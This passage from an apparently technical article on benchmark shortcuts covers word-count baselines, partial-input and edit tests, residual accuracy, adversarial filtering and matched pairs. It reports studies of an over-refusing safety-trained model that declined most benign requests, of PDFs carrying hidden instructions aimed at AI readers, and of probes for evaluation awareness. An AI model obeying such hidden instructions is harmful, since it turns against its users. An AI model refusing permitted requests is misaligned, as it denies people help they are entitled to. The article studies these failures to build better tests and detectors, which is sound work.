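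These chains usually contain the final answer, often several times, so the task is partly to pick out the right number. Hiding the answer in the unshuffled chains lowered GPT-OSS's accuracy from 91.3% to 73.3%. Chen and colleagues argue that the model wasn't just choosing the most frequent candidate, because inserting a false answer three times as often as the true one barely changed its accuracy, even when the words were shuffled. But they hid the answer only in chains with intact lines, so it is unclear how much a model could work out from shuffled words that don't include the answer.

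The results also depend on the task. On programming problems, shuffling the words lowered OLMo's score from 55.9% to 0.3% and DeepSeek's from 63.5% to 27.2%. On graduate-level science questions, the three models lost 9 to 16 points.

Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, measured how much of the order in a chain of thought a model needs. In one test on 1,500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a model scored 49.9% with the question alone and 84.2% with the full reasoning. Shuffling the sentences barely changed accuracy (83.5%). Shuffling all the words lowered it to 69.6%, which still preserved more than half of the benefit of the reasoning. Keeping runs of three words intact raised accuracy to 78.3%, recovering 63% of the gap between shuffled words and shuffled sentences.

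Wang and Wei checked several simpler explanations. Removing sentences that stated the answer made little or no difference, and Wikipedia passages on the same topic gave almost no benefit. When they shuffled the question instead of the reasoning, the model needed much longer runs of intact words. The tolerance for shuffled reasoning therefore may not extend to safety benchmark prompts, where a short request may state only once who is doing what to whom.

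Even with these results, a bag-of-words classifier is not a good substitute for a language model that reads shuffled text, because a linear classifier can't do calculations with the numbers in a jumbled proof. If a benchmark's linear baseline is at chance but a language model does well on the shuffled items, the words contain enough information for a reader with the right knowledge. Someone still has to check whether using that knowledge is part of the judgement the benchmark is meant to test.

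### Which other baselines to run

Each of the following baselines can find something that single-word counts miss.

| Baseline | What it receives | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| N-grams | Counts of two to four adjacent words | Set phrases and local order |
| Position | Only the slot of each option | Right answers that favour one slot |
| Length | The number of words or characters | Longer or shorter right answers |
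| Overlap | The share of words that two parts have in common | Copied or repeated wording |
| Random forest | Single-word counts | Combinations such as *disable* with *firewall* |
| Small order-aware model | The text in its original order, or part of it | Ordered cues and awkward phrasing |

The only training the position baseline needs is finding the most common slot in the training items. Overlap, like length, needs only one number per item and its AUROC, and an AUROC well below 0.5 matters here too. In PAWS, for example, word-swapped pairs have exactly the same words, but back translations needed a similarity of only 0.9. In a less carefully balanced version of the dataset, slightly *lower* overlap could therefore point to a paraphrase.

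*Just Ask Jev* (2026) compares a detector of AI alignment failures with two simple baselines on 31 benchmarks. One baseline uses length, and the other is a TF-IDF classifier on words, bigrams and runs of characters. The detector beat both baselines on 25 of the 31 benchmarks. Requiring it to beat both is a stricter test than comparing it with the same baseline on every benchmark.

The study also shows that a trained baseline can fail just because it has too little data. The TF-IDF classifier's median AUROC was 0.656 with 16 labelled items and 0.750 with 64, though the latter was measured on fewer benchmarks. On one benchmark with only nine negative items, its AUROC was 0.207, which the study attributes to noise from cross-validation. A chance-level result on a small benchmark may therefore mean that the classifier had too few examples to learn a cue it would find with more training data.

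The small order-aware model could be an LSTM or a small pretrained language model, trained on the same items as the word baseline. A high score from it is harder to interpret, because a model that reads the whole text in order may have learned the intended task. The LSTM's 71.1% on PAWS-Wiki could reflect sensitivity to meaning, awkward phrasing in the swapped sentences, or both. Training the same model on only one sentence of each pair would help separate these explanations, because judging whether two sentences are paraphrases requires reading both.

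## Testing whether the evaluated model uses the cue

Even when a baseline predicts a benchmark's labels well, the evaluated model may not use the same cues. To find out whether it does, researchers have to experiment on the model itself.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI, a language inference dataset, and tested whether the models used ten surface patterns that predict a label, such as negation in the hypothesis. They had GPT-4o rewrite items to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, then measured how far the model's probability for the label associated with that pattern fell. BERT used nine of the patterns and RoBERTa used six. They found no sign that either model used the pattern combining *always* or *every* in the premise with *never* or *no* in the hypothesis, even though it raised the odds of its label tenfold.

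The same procedure on film reviews tested 13 features that strongly predict sentiment, and BERT depended on none of them. BERT may still have used sentiment words. The edits had to preserve each review's sentiment, so GPT-4o presumably replaced one positive word with another, and BERT did not need that particular word.

### Do language inference models ignore the premise?

Classifiers that read only the hypothesis do far better than chance on SNLI, so many researchers suspected that models trained on whole items ignore the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger tested this by running RoBERTa on items whose premises they had edited to change the correct label. In one original premise, a girl is walking an ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert. In the edited premise, the ox is carrying her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. A model that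 used only the hypothesis would give the same answer to both versions.

RoBERTa got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items right, compared with 91% of the ordinary test items. In a related task, where the model decides whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely, it got about three quarters of 300 edited items right, compared with 82% of the ordinary ones. Its worst result was 42%, on SNLI items whose label had changed from "neutral" to "entailment". The edits didn't remove the purposes and causes that crowd workers had added to neutral hypotheses, so the old cue may explain some of these mistakes. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning that models might ignore context, but not proof that they do.

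In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated the edit by replacing each item's premise with one from another item chosen at random. An unrelated premise normally makes "neutral" the right answer, so they counted how many of a model's "entailment" and "contradiction" answers changed after the replacement.

The results depended heavily on the dataset. On RTE, a small inference dataset, fine-tuned models changed 97% to 100% of their answers. On MultiNLI they changed only 47% to 82%, even though the new premise had nothing to do with the hypothesis. The partial-input score did not reliably predict how many answers would change. Models given only part of the input also did very well on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension dataset, but models trained on whole items changed at least 97.6% of their answers there.

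### Why training on the benchmark's labels matters

A model can learn the quirks in how a benchmark was collected most easily by training on that benchmark's own labels. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (Utama, Moosavi and colleagues, 2021) tested RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning on 512 MultiNLI examples per label. Its accuracy on MultiNLI rose from 51.1% to 84.3%. Its accuracy fell from 62.6% to 54.8% on HANS, where shared words are a misleading sign of entailment and random guessing would score 50%. In the part of HANS built around simple word overlap, the fine-tuned model was right on fewer than 10% of the items where the second sentence does not follow from the first.

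The same thing happened with paraphrases. Fine-tuning on Quora Question Pairs raised the model's F1 on that dataset from 35.4 to 82.1 but lowered it on PAWS from 51.8 to 29.6. Utama and colleagues point out that the training data contained few or no examples in which word overlap was misleading, so training did not discourage the model from relying on overlap.

Labelled examples in a prompt can have a similar effect. When Elazar and colleagues swapped the premises in MultiNLI, GPT-3 changed 92.9% of its answers with no examples in the prompt, 66.0% with three and 62.0% with nine, even though the examples raised its ordinary accuracy. The examples may have made GPT-3 less inclined to answer "neutral", so that it needed stronger evidence from the new premise to change its answer. Nine examples are hardly enough to teach a model which words predict which label.

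### The four tests

Xu and Gao designed four tests for failure-attribution benchmarks. Each item is the log of an AI agent's failed run, and a judge, usually a language model, has to identify the step or agent that caused the failure. The benchmarks are meant to test whether the judge can compare a step with the rest of the run. In one log, an agent decides it is time to put a book on the sofa, and only the earlier steps show that it has not found the book.

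Their test of input restriction gives a simple predictor only part of the log. Most of their predictors score each step separately and choose the one with the highest score:

Ŷ = argmaxₜ s(xₜ, t, T)

Here xₜ is the text of step t, and T is the number of steps. Each step's score depends only on that step's text, so the predictor cannot compare steps. Its exact accuracy is the share of logs in which it picks the labelled step.

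To measure cue following, researchers move the cue and leave the error where it is. Let c(X) be the step that the cue points to in log X, τ(X) the edited log, and f(X) the judge's answer. The follow rate is

F = P(f(τ(X)) = c(τ(X)) given that f(X) = c(X) and c(τ(X)) ≠ c(X))

A judge whose answer always moves with the cue has F = 1. Xu and Gao also report how much accuracy changes, because moving the cue can make a judge stop finding the error without choosing the cue's new location. A word in a safety prompt has no such location, so the closest equivalent test is to replace a predictive word without changing the correct label and check whether the detector's answer changes.

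Residual accuracy is the judge's accuracy on the items that the baseline gets wrong. It is best read together with gains and losses. Gains, G, are the share of all items that the judge gets right and the baseline wrong, and losses, L, are the share for which the reverse holds. Items that both get right or both get wrong cancel out, so

accuracy of judge − accuracy of baseline = G − L

residual accuracy = G / (1 − accuracy of baseline)

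Residual accuracy alone can make a model look better than it is because it leaves out the cases that the baseline gets right and the model gets wrong. In a set of 168 logs from an agent that searches videos, always guessing the final step finds the error in 123 logs and misses it in 45. GPT-4.1 finds 27 of those 45 errors, a residual accuracy of 60%. But it also misses 39 errors that the guess finds, so it is right on 12 fewer logs overall, a gap of 7.1 percentage points.

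The remaining test, aggregation, leaves every answer unchanged and recomputes the scores with a different mix of items or a different metric. If two methods then swap ranks, their order depends on the mix of items or metric the benchmark's makers chose.

### ALFAgent: two cues in one set of logs

The benchmark Who&When Pro contains 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game about household tasks. Each run has 30 steps and one error, caused by an instruction that was deliberately added to the agent's prompt at a single step.

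Xu and Gao's word classifier is a logistic regression on TF-IDF features of single words and bigrams, applied to one step at a time. With all runs of a task kept in the same fold, it picked the faulty step in all 311 logs. GPT-4.1, which was given the whole log but not trained on the labels, picked the faulty step in 58.8% of them.

The classifier needed only the reasoning that the agent wrote at each step. Without that text, its accuracy fell to 21.2%. Some error steps contain stock phrases such as "repetitive loop", but deleting these phrases and retraining the classifier left its accuracy at 98.4%. Some of its largest weights are on common words such as *already*, *so* and *now*. A similar classifier found 95.2% of the errors in 3,276 logs from another agent system, smolagents, so the problem isn't confined to ALFAgent.

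The point where the reasoning stops is a second cue. In ALFAgent's logs, the steps after the error contain no reasoning, so the rule "choose the last step with reasoning" finds the error in 310 of 311 cases. The word classifier cannot use this rule because the rule requires comparing steps, but a judge that reads the whole log can.

To move this cue, the researchers filled in the empty reasoning after the error, so that the last step with reasoning became step 30. In one version, they added the same generic sentence to every step. In the other, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a sentence about the purpose of each step's action. They tested language models that had not been trained on the labels, as well as two small Qwen models fine-tuned on the labels, with two training runs for each Qwen model.

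| Judge | Original logs (%) | Generic sentence added (%) | Task-related reasoning added (%) | Change with task-related reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8 | 61.1 | 54.7 | −4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2 | 54.7 | 48.2 | −9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 51.4 | 50.5 | 46.9 | −4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned, run 1 | 99.7 | 86.5 | 64.0 | −35.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned, run 2 | 99.7 | 98.4 | 68.8 | −30.9 |
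| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned, run 1 | 100.0 | 70.4 | 2.3 | −97.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned, run 2 | 99.7 | 40.5 | 0.6 | −99.0 |

On the original logs, the fine-tuned judges scored about 41 points higher than GPT-4.1. Adding task-related reasoning after the error lowered their scores by 31 to 99 points, while the untuned judges lost at most 9. The word classifier cannot detect where the reasoning stops, but it also lost 9 points, so some of the added sentences evidently look like errors themselves. This effect is far too small to explain the fine-tuned judges' losses.

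The follow rate alone would not have shown this damage. No more than 8.4% of the fine-tuned judges' answers moved to step 30. Most of the wrong answers were other steps after the error, often step 29. When the added text was the generic sentence, every answer that the 8-billion-parameter model newly got wrong moved to the step just after the error, where the original reasoning ends and the added sentences begin. Adding the same sentence to the steps before the error changed the fine-tuned judges' accuracy by no more than 0.3 points, so the damage came from making it unclear where the reasoning ends rather than from the extra text itself.

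GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 had correctly named the last step that contained reasoning 361 times, and none of those answers changed to step 30 when the task-related reasoning was added. The two models don't seem to depend on the exact wording of the error step either. When DeepSeek paraphrased it, their accuracy rose by 1.4 and 0.4 points, well within the margin of error. GPT-4.1 also did worse on the logs where a judge that searched for telltale phrases would have done best. It was right on only 15% of the logs whose error step contained a stock phrase about a loop or repetition, against 68% of the others.

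But the paraphrases did not remove the wording cue, since the word classifier, without retraining, still found the error in 273 of 285 paraphrased logs. The paraphrases also kept the claims made in the error step, so the test can't show whether the judges rely on those claims. Some claims are reasonable evidence of a mistake even without the rest of the log. In one error step, for example, the agent argues that a CD will do in place of a cellphone, which a careful reader might reject immediately. Xu and Gao acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish plainly stated mistakes from traces of how the errors were introduced.

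### AFTraj: how two methods can tie at 82 of 163

The official test for AFTraj, another of the benchmarks, has 163 failed runs. A method reads each run turn by turn, and its answer is the turn it names when it first raises an alarm. The word classifier gets only the current turn, while GPT-4.1 gets everything up to that point. The classifier was trained on 1,264 runs of other tasks, and GPT-4.1 had no such training. Each was right on 82 of the 163 failures (50.3%).

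| | GPT-4.1 right | GPT-4.1 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier right | 36 | 46 | 82 |
| Word classifier wrong | 46 | 35 | 81 |
| Total | 82 | 81 | 163 |

Gains and losses are both 46/163, or 28.2%, so they cancel. GPT-4.1's residual accuracy is 46/81, or 56.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.8% to 67.6%.

If GPT-4.1 and the word classifier succeeded independently, we would expect them to share about 82 × 82/163 = 41 correct answers, but they shared 36. GPT-4.1 identified 43.9% (36/82) of the failures that the word classifier found and did slightly better on those the classifier missed. We would not expect this if GPT-4.1 relied on the same words.

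The tie comes from the mix of failures. The benchmark's makers injected the error in 108 of the runs, and the agent went wrong by itself in the other 55, which they call natural failures.

| Failures | Number | Word classifier right | GPT-4.1 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 108 | 71 (65.7%) | 52 (48.1%) |
| Natural | 55 | 11 (20.0%) | 30 (54.5%) |
| All | 163 | 82 (50.3%) | 82 (50.3%) |

The classifier wins by 19 on injected failures and loses by 19 on natural ones. If w is the weight given to injected failures, its lead over GPT-4.1 in percentage points is

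17.6w − 34.5(1 − w)

This is zero at w = 66.3%, the share of injected failures in the test. With equal weights, GPT-4.1 would lead by about 8.5 points. The natural failures matter more for debugging real agents, and the classifier is right on only one in five of them.

The mix of failures also affects which method ranks first. A probe on the activations of Qwen3-8B found 101 errors and DeepSeek V4 Pro found 99, but the probe leads only if injected failures make up more than 63.0% of the test. The confidence interval for that threshold runs from 38.1% to 92.0%, so the test can't establish which method is better.

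The type of task may also explain some of the contrast. Every coding failure in the test is injected, while most failures in general agent tasks are natural. Among the 68 general agent tasks, the classifier's gap between injected and natural failures shrinks from 45.7 points to 12.5, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Xu and Gao therefore ran a separate experiment on 468 failures from such tasks. On injected errors, a classifier using the words of a turn scored 64.2%, while one using only features such as length and position scored 44.6%. On natural errors, the word classifier did no better than the other (58.1% against 63.1%). Injected errors therefore seem to have recognisable wording even within one type of task.

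The choice of metric can also create a tie. In Aegis, the third benchmark in the study, the task is to identify which agents in a conversation were at fault. On micro-F1, which pools correct and incorrect accusations across all conversations, GPT-4.1 scores 50.0% and blaming every agent scores 49.2%. Blaming everyone finds many of the guilty agents, and under micro-F1 this makes up for the false accusations. When an answer must name exactly the right set of agents, GPT-4.1 scores 20.7% and blaming everyone scores 1.5%.

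### A paired test of refusals

In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied the idea of editing to safety training. They took 150 harmful prompts and masked one token at a time to estimate which words most affected a model's refusals. For each prompt, GPT-4o then wrote a request that kept those words but had a harmless purpose, such as education or defending a computer system. A model that judges the purpose of a request should refuse the original and answer the harmless one.

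They tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model after safety training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They also tested a version trained with their own method, which adds benign requests containing sensitive words to the training data and makes the model less dependent on the prompt's format.

| Safety training | Harmful prompts handled safely (%) | Benign partners refused (%) | Difference (points) |
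|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 98.67 | 94.67 | 4.00 |
| With the researchers' changes | 98.00 | 32.67 | 65.33 |

On harmful prompts alone, the two models look almost identical, but the ordinary model refused 142 of 150 harmless requests paired with those prompts. It still solved 91.8% of a set of maths problems, so it wasn't refusing everything. Safety training is the likely cause of the refusals, because the model's average refusal rate on harmless prompts in three other test sets rose from under 2% before the training to 74% afterwards.

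Sensitive words are the most plausible explanation for the refusals, but the test doesn't isolate them. GPT-4o wrote new requests instead of changing a few words, and those requests usually stay close to the original topic. A model that refused anything about computer attacks would produce much the same result as one that reacted to the word *exploit*. A third set of requests, with the same harmless purposes but without the sensitive words, would help separate these explanations. The improved model's result may also be somewhat inflated, because the model was trained on benign requests that GPT-4o wrote in the same way, though from different harmful prompts.

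### Edits that change more than the cue

An edit that changes the cue may also change the correct answer. In a human check of 100 edits from *UNMASK*, 94 kept their original label. A perfect classifier should change its answer on the other six, and those changes could be mistaken for reliance on the cue. Ravuru and Srivastava also warn that an edit can't hold every other property of a text fixed. When an item contained several patterns, they removed them all at once, so the measured effect may exaggerate the importance of each pattern.

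Randomly swapped premises carry a similar risk. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swapped SNLI items by hand and found that "neutral" was right for only 70% of them, so they left that dataset out. Its sentences describe photographs, and many mention a man or a woman, whom annotators assume to be the same person in both sentences, so a random premise can easily contradict the hypothesis. Swapping can also miss a shortcut. A model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment will pass, because two unrelated sentences share few words.

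An edit can make an item harder without changing its label, for example by adding text or making it less natural. Researchers can check for this by making the same kind of edit where it shouldn't affect the cue, as Xu and Gao did when they added their sentence before the error. Researchers can also have someone label the edited items without knowing the intended answer. Srikanth and Rudinger did this for all 600 of their edited items and found substantial agreement, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.78 on one half and 0.76 on the other.

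Test results also depend on where the cue appears and whether the model favours a particular answer. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained models to ignore hints such as "I believe the answer is B", which they always placed before the question. The training worked well when hints came before the answer options, but when hints came at the end of the prompt, two of the four training methods reduced the models' tendency to follow wrong hints by less than a tenth. Another method seemed to make one model resistant to hints in more positions, largely because the model had started to favour the letter D, which it chose for 54% of questions without a hint. A model that keeps answering D will rarely follow a hint for another letter, whether or not it has learned to ignore hints.

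Their models also became less likely to follow *correct* hints, by about the same amount as for wrong ones. A detector whose output stays the same when *bomb* is removed from a request may likewise be failing to use good evidence, so it helps to test both edits that should change the answer and edits that shouldn't.

### When the baseline misses too little

Residual accuracy can be measured only if the baseline makes enough mistakes. On ALFAgent, the word classifier makes none, so residual accuracy would be zero divided by zero. The rule based on the end of the reasoning misses only one log, in which no step has any reasoning. Neither GPT-4.1 nor Claude Sonnet 5 found that error in the original logs, but a score of 0 out of 1 is almost no evidence about either model. The better a cue predicts the labels, the fewer mistakes remain for measuring residual accuracy. When the cue predicts nearly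 all of them, editing the items is the only useful test of the two.

The margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way with the 81 misses on AFTraj, but it would be about 30 points with ten misses and a residual accuracy of 60%.

Wrong labels also have a disproportionate effect on residual accuracy, which is accuracy on the items the baseline misses. Suppose 20 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a baseline with 96% accuracy misses 40 items, including all 20 of those. A judge that answers every question correctly would then have a residual accuracy of only 50%, because half of the 40 labels are wrong. Failure attribution is especially prone to this problem because more than one step can reasonably be blamed for a failure, and Xu and Gao count only the step in the released labels. Someone should therefore read the items the baseline misses before comparing models on them, which would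 take an afternoon at most for 40 items.

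## Repairing the benchmark and reporting the result

If a bag-of-words model scores 80% on a benchmark with two equally common labels, and the words it relies on look like shortcuts, the benchmark's makers can keep the data and narrow their claim, collect new items, add matched pairs, filter out items that are easy for the baseline, or report separate scores for the items the baseline gets right and the items it gets wrong.

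Narrowing the claim is the easiest option. A paper can still report that a detector with a 98% score is good at separating the two collections of prompts it was tested on. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) also allow for this in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. Their audit flags questions about images and videos that a model can answer from the text alone. The designer then decides whether to diversify the answers, rewrite the question or accept the bias.

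Reporting separate scores for easy and hard items doesn't require new data either. Gururangan and colleagues used their hypothesis-only classifier to split language inference test sets this way. Since every item stays in the benchmark, the overall score remains comparable with older results. But the hard items are a biased sample, because their cues tend to point to the wrong answer, as in the hard test of ETHICS.

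New items help only if the benchmark's makers also change how they collect them. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, found that crowd workers who write test sentences from scratch tend to repeat themselves. They therefore required each pair of sentences to include a word from a randomly assigned how-to article, which made the topics much more varied. Gardner and colleagues suggest similar measures, such as prompting writers with pictures instead of text. They also point out that hiring more writers evens out personal habits but not shared ones, such as those that come from reading the same instructions. Taking a safety benchmark's harmful and harmless requests from the same source would also help, because the source then couldn't reveal the label.

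### How AFLite removes easy items

Adversarial filtering removes the items that a chosen model finds easy. AFLite, a widely used version, was developed for WinoGrande, a test of common sense in which a model fills a blank with one of two options. After people had checked the questions, Sakaguchi and colleagues had about 53,000 left. They then filtered them as follows:

1. Fine-tune the language model RoBERTa on 6,000 questions and discard those questions. Use the model to turn each of the other 47,000 into an embedding (a list of numbers).
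2. Train a logistic regression on the embeddings of 10,000 random questions and predict the answers to the rest. Do this 64 times with different random questions.
3. Calculate each question's predictability, which is the share of its held-out predictions that were right.
4. Remove the 500 most predictable questions, but only those with a predictability of at least 0.75.
5. Go back to step 2 with the remaining questions. Stop when a round removes fewer than 500.

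In the first round, each question is held out about 50 times. If the classifiers answer a question correctly in 45 of those 50, the question's predictability is 0.9 and it becomes a candidate for removal. The final set had 12,282 questions, about a quarter of the original 47,000.

The procedure repeats because removing some items changes which of the others are predictable. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, compared AFLite with a single round of filtering by one model. With datasets of the same size, RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI, a language inference dataset, was 72.1% after the single round and 62.6% after AFLite.

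Anyone can run the same loop with word counts instead of embeddings, but it will then remove only questions whose answers word counts can predict. One question that AFLite removed from WinoGrande asks which toys a monkey found exciting, the balls he loved or the blocks he ignored. The positive word *exciting* goes with the toys he loved, and a model can learn this pattern without knowing anything about monkeys or toys. The pattern depends on a combination of words, so single-word statistics miss it. A filter based on such statistics reduced the separation between the two answers in the embeddings, measured by KL divergence, only from 2.53 to 2.42, while AFLite reduced it to 0.12.

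### Why the filter's own baseline is no longer a test

Removing the items a baseline gets right lowers its score, whatever the quality of the benchmark. Suppose a benchmark's makers assign 1,000 labels by tossing a coin. A baseline gets about 500 right. If the makers delete 300 of those, the same predictions are right on about 200 of the remaining 700 items, or 29%, even though the labels are still random.

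The KL divergence of 0.12 is weak evidence for the same reason, since it measures the embeddings that AFLite used for filtering. A baseline that played no part in the filtering is more informative. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with RoBERTa's embeddings, a separate baseline that used only associations between words and labels fell from 54.5% to 41.9%, and BERT given only the hypothesis fell from 71.5% to 48.4%. The filter therefore removed cues that other models could use, but probably not all of them. It is hard to judge how many remain because the filtered data contain many more "neutral" items, so always answering "neutral" would score above a third.

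Another useful control is to remove the same number of items at random. Brown and colleagues used it on VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of rooms, where the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". They tested a video model trained on 10,000 questions from the same templates.

| Version of VSI-Bench | Score with video | Score without video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
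| Original | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| After hand-written filters removed 54% of questions | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| After random removal of 54%, on average | – | – | 12.4 |

The filters targeted questions with guessable answers, so lower scores without video are expected. The wider gap between scores with and without video is better evidence, because removing questions at random did not produce it. An automatic loop modelled on AFLite widened the gap less, to between 14.1 and 14.7. The gap barely changed for models that had already scored poorly without video.

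Filtering can introduce new cues by changing the mix of answers, so the whole audit needs repeating on the filtered set. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they did not repeat it. Their filters also removed 85.7% of one type of question about directions and only 2.3% of an easier type, so they released the filtered set as a separate benchmark instead of a replacement for the original.

### What filtering does to difficulty and label noise

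Filtering SNLI with AFLite lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 92.6% to 62.6%. The smaller training set explains little of the drop, because RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on a random subset of the same size. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues accept that the filter may have removed genuinely easy items as well as items with cues.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that removing the items a model answers correctly can make a benchmark less valid. If the filtering model already understands negation, few items about negation will survive, and a later model that can't handle negation may do well. They also warn that a new model can outscore the filtering model just by making different mistakes, because the items that only the new model gets wrong have been removed. Phang, Chen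 and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested AFLite with 18 different filtering models and found that stronger ones lowered scores more. In smaller experiments, they found that datasets written to fool a particular model were disproportionately hard for that model, so using them to compare it with others would be unfair.

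Filtering tends to keep wrongly labelled items. If a plainly harmful request is labelled "harmless", most classifiers will predict "harmful", and the filter will keep the item because it appears difficult. Suppose 200 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and the filter removes 75% of the correctly labelled items but only 10% of the wrongly labelled ones. That leaves 2,450 correct labels and 180 wrong ones, so the error rate rises from 2% to 6.8%.

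*Dataset Cartography* (2020) found that the items a model keeps getting wrong throughout training are frequently labelling errors, which supports the idea that wrong labels look like difficult items. But mislabelled items can also look easy. Le Bras and colleagues reversed some labels in an artificial dataset, and AFLite removed most of the affected items, presumably because a planted cue predicted the reversed label.

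Even a small increase in wrong labels can change which model looks best, according to *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, and could confirm only 668 without changes. They corrected another 1,143 and left the remaining 689 as uncertain. Eight language models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised version.

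People should therefore check the surviving items, and ideally all items before filtering. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean exam benchmark, used four models only to select difficult questions, cutting 68,214 to 3,466. It relied on official answer keys and human checks to establish that they were valid. Filtering should also keep both questions in a matched pair or remove both. Workers wrote the WinoGrande questions in pairs, but AFLite could remove one and keep the other, and about a third of the final questions have no partner.

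### Matched pairs and local edits

A local edit changes as little of an item as possible, and someone then labels the new version. If the label changes, the two versions form a matched pair. Local editing adds items on which a cue is misleading, while filtering deletes items on which the cue works.

Gardner and colleagues worked out when such edits remove a link between a word and a label. Let p be the share of items containing the word that are harmful, and s the probability that an edit changes the label. If the word stays in the text and edits are equally likely to change either label, the harmful share among the edited items is

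p′ = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

Suppose 65% of requests containing *download* are harmful. If half of the edits change the label, the harmful share after editing, p′, is 50% whatever p was. If every edit changes the label, p′ is 35%, and *download* predicts a harmless request as strongly as it predicted a harmful one before. Keeping the originals with the edited versions then brings the share to 50%, so a benchmark of matched pairs has to include both members of every pair.

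*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) includes edits that led to both outcomes. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, the median word had an s of 0.43, and almost no word in the edited questions predicted the answer. In film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews contained about as many predictive words as the originals.

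The formula covers only words that stay in the text. If a benchmark's makers always turn a harmless request into a harmful one by changing *my* to *his*, as in "how do I open the lock on his garage?", those two words will predict the label perfectly. In some pairs, the same change should make a harmful request harmless, as it does in "I found Tom's wallet. How do I move the money in it to my account?" Pairs that contain the same words in a different order, as in PAWS, avoid this problem but test only sensitivity to order.

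Reporting how often a model gets both members of a pair right is also useful, because a model that answers "harmful" to everything gets half of the items right but none of the pairs.

### Hidden instructions in PDFs

Matched pairs don't help if the program that makes them leaves a trace in only one member of each pair. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) introduces a benchmark for detecting instructions hidden in PDF files. White text, tiny fonts or off-page placement hide the instructions from a person, but an AI system that extracts the file's text still receives them. The benchmark has 29,322 files made from 4,983 base documents, and 9,774 of the files contain a hidden instruction.

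The test set had 2,919 files, and the split kept all versions of a base document together. A TF-IDF classifier that used only the extracted text classified every test file correctly. But the program that inserted the instructions had also wrapped each one in a fixed marker for checking the files. The classifier's most important words included parts of these markers and other artificial phrases. An attacker would have no reason to add them, so the perfect score is very weak evidence that the classifier can detect real attacks.

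Thienpreecha and Subramanian's main detector combines features of the PDF's structure with extracted text, with the known markers removed from the text. It had an F1 of 0.960 and an AUROC of 0.998 on the test set. They also tested it on 973 matched pairs, each a file with a hidden instruction and a harmless variant of the same document. Using a threshold, it classified 95.9% of these files correctly. It also gave the file with the instruction the higher score in all 973 pairs, a comparison that doesn't depend on a threshold.

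The matched variants were also a harder test of false alarms. The detector raised 78 false alarms on the whole test set, and the published accuracies imply that nearly all were on the 973 matched variants, a rate of about 8%, compared with almost none on the other 973 harmless files.

The TF-IDF classifier still got a perfect test score, which implies that it classified both files in every pair correctly. It could tell them apart because only one file in each pair contained the marker. Putting the marker in both files, or in neither, would have prevented this.

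Shuffling the labels couldn't have revealed the problem either, because the link between the markers and the labels is also real signal, and shuffling destroys it too. The main detector's AUROC fell to 0.507 with shuffled labels, which Thienpreecha and Subramanian take as evidence of real signal, but it would also fall if the detector relied only on the markers.

Removing the known markers may not have removed every trace of the program. Classifiers that used only the PDF's structure did much worse (F1 of 0.502 and 0.651), so the main detector probably relies heavily on the text. Retraining the TF-IDF classifier on the cleaned text would show how much of the result still comes from vocabulary. The main detector also did poorly on some unfamiliar attacks. When it had not been trained on instructions spelled out by the first letters of words or lines, it ranked the right file higher in only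 42.4% of pairs. All the documents were artificial and one page long, so performance on ordinary PDFs could be quite different.

### Training a probe on matching formats

The same repair can apply to the data that train a probe. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* separates a prompt's purpose from its format by using four kinds of prompt:

| | Evaluation | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
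| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | User requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free-form text | Opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark | User requests from ShareGPT |

The usual training data consist of benchmark questions and free-form user requests, so format always matches purpose. A probe trained on these two groups labelled 94.5% of the rewritten user requests "evaluation" and none of the MuTual lines. Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout.

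Training the probe on all four kinds of prompt reduced its error on rewritten user requests from 94.5% to 7.2%. The probe also labelled all MuTual lines "evaluation". So the activations contain enough information to separate the groups without relying on layout alone.

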